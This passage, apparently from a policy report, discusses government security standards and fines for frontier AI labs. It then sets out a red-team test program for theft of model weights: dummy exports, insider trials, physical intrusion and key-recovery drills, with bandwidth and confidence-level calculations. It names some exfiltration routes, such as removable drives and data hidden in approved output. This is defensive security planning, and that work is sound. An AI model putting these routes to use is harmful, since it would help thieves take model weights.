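Mitch and colleagues say that government-led rules may be justified if decision-makers believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter options make more sense if they think the risk is smaller. In their example of government standards, developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train would have to defend against attacks by states. Hackers from the NSA or the government's civilian cybersecurity agency could test those defenses.

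The fines in that example might be too small to change a lab's decisions. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping them at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2%. For a lab with $40 billion in revenue, the cap would be $800 million, much less than the cost of the $2 billion security measure in the earlier example. Regulators could also halt training or deployment until the lab fixed the problem, which would be a much stronger threat because a large idle campus may cost $500 million a month.

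### A test program for weights

A lab can start testing without waiting for a regulator. The program below covers the main ways weights or keys could get out. Its limits are judgments that assume a trillion-parameter model, a cap of 1 megabit per second and a backup key that needs three of five custodians.

| Test | What happens | Results that count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy export | Testers inside the enclave try to send out a file the size of the weights | More than 10.8 GB leaves in 24 hours, or 125 GB leaves before staff stop it |
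| Single-insider trial | One employee tries to take the dummy file without help | The employee exports the file, gets its key or approves their own request; a colleague approves a fake request without checking it |
| Physical entry | Testers try to enter the building and carry out a marked drive | A tester gets into a secure area without an escort, connects a device or leaves with the drive; guards take more than five minutes to answer an alarm |
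| Key recovery drill | Custodians restore a test key with two of them unexpectedly absent | Three custodians can't restore it within four hours, two can, or the key appears outside the hardware module |

The dummy file should contain random numbers in the same format as the real weights, because testers could compress a file of zeros to almost nothing. The dummy file also needs the same encryption, permissions and storage as the real weights, or testers will examine the wrong defenses. They should try to get the file out through the management network, on removable drives and hidden in approved output, as well as through the main connection.

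The two limits in the first row test different controls. At 1 megabit per second, at most 10.8 GB can leave in a day, so if more leaves, the cap has failed or the testers have found a way around it. A thief copying data at the capped rate needs between 11 and 12 days to remove 125 GB, the size of a heavily compressed copy, so staff have to notice and stop the transfer within that time.

For the single-insider trials, the lab should recruit employees from different jobs, including a researcher, a storage administrator and someone who runs the login system. They know shortcuts that an outside tester would miss. Each needs written permission so that nobody fires or prosecutes them for taking part. The real weights must be off limits. Some trials should copy the Teixeira case by having the employee openly look at files that their job doesn't require. If no report reaches the security team within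 a day, the lab has failed that trial too.

Physical tests should include night shifts and deliveries. At a building that follows the SL5 overlay, testers would check whether the mantraps and two-person rule, which Thiergart and colleagues call for, work when staff are tired or in a hurry. Armed guards make surprise tests dangerous, so a supervisor who can stop the test should be with the guards, and the local police should know about the test.

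The key recovery drill fails if the custodians can't restore the key, because the lab could then lose its own backups in an emergency. It also fails if two custodians can do what should take three, because thieves would then need to recruit only two people.

Passing a few tests proves little. If a lab passes *n* independent trials in a row, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

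1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials passed in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

A lab can automate dummy exports and run hundreds of them, including one after every change to the network. It can't run physical and insider tests that often, so it should vary them rather than repeat the same one. The figures from these tests also apply only to attackers like the testers. A team of ten hired experts has far fewer resources than the 1,000-person state operation that SL5 is meant to withstand, and is unlikely to find a back door that a state has hidden in a chip.

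The testers should not report to the people who run the defenses, and those people should not know when the tests will happen. An independent director should receive the full results, and the lab can publish how many tests it ran and how many it failed. The lab should also decide beforehand what it will stop doing if it fails a test. For example, if testers get the dummy file out, the lab could ban new copies of the real weights until it has closed the route they used and a second team has tried that route again.
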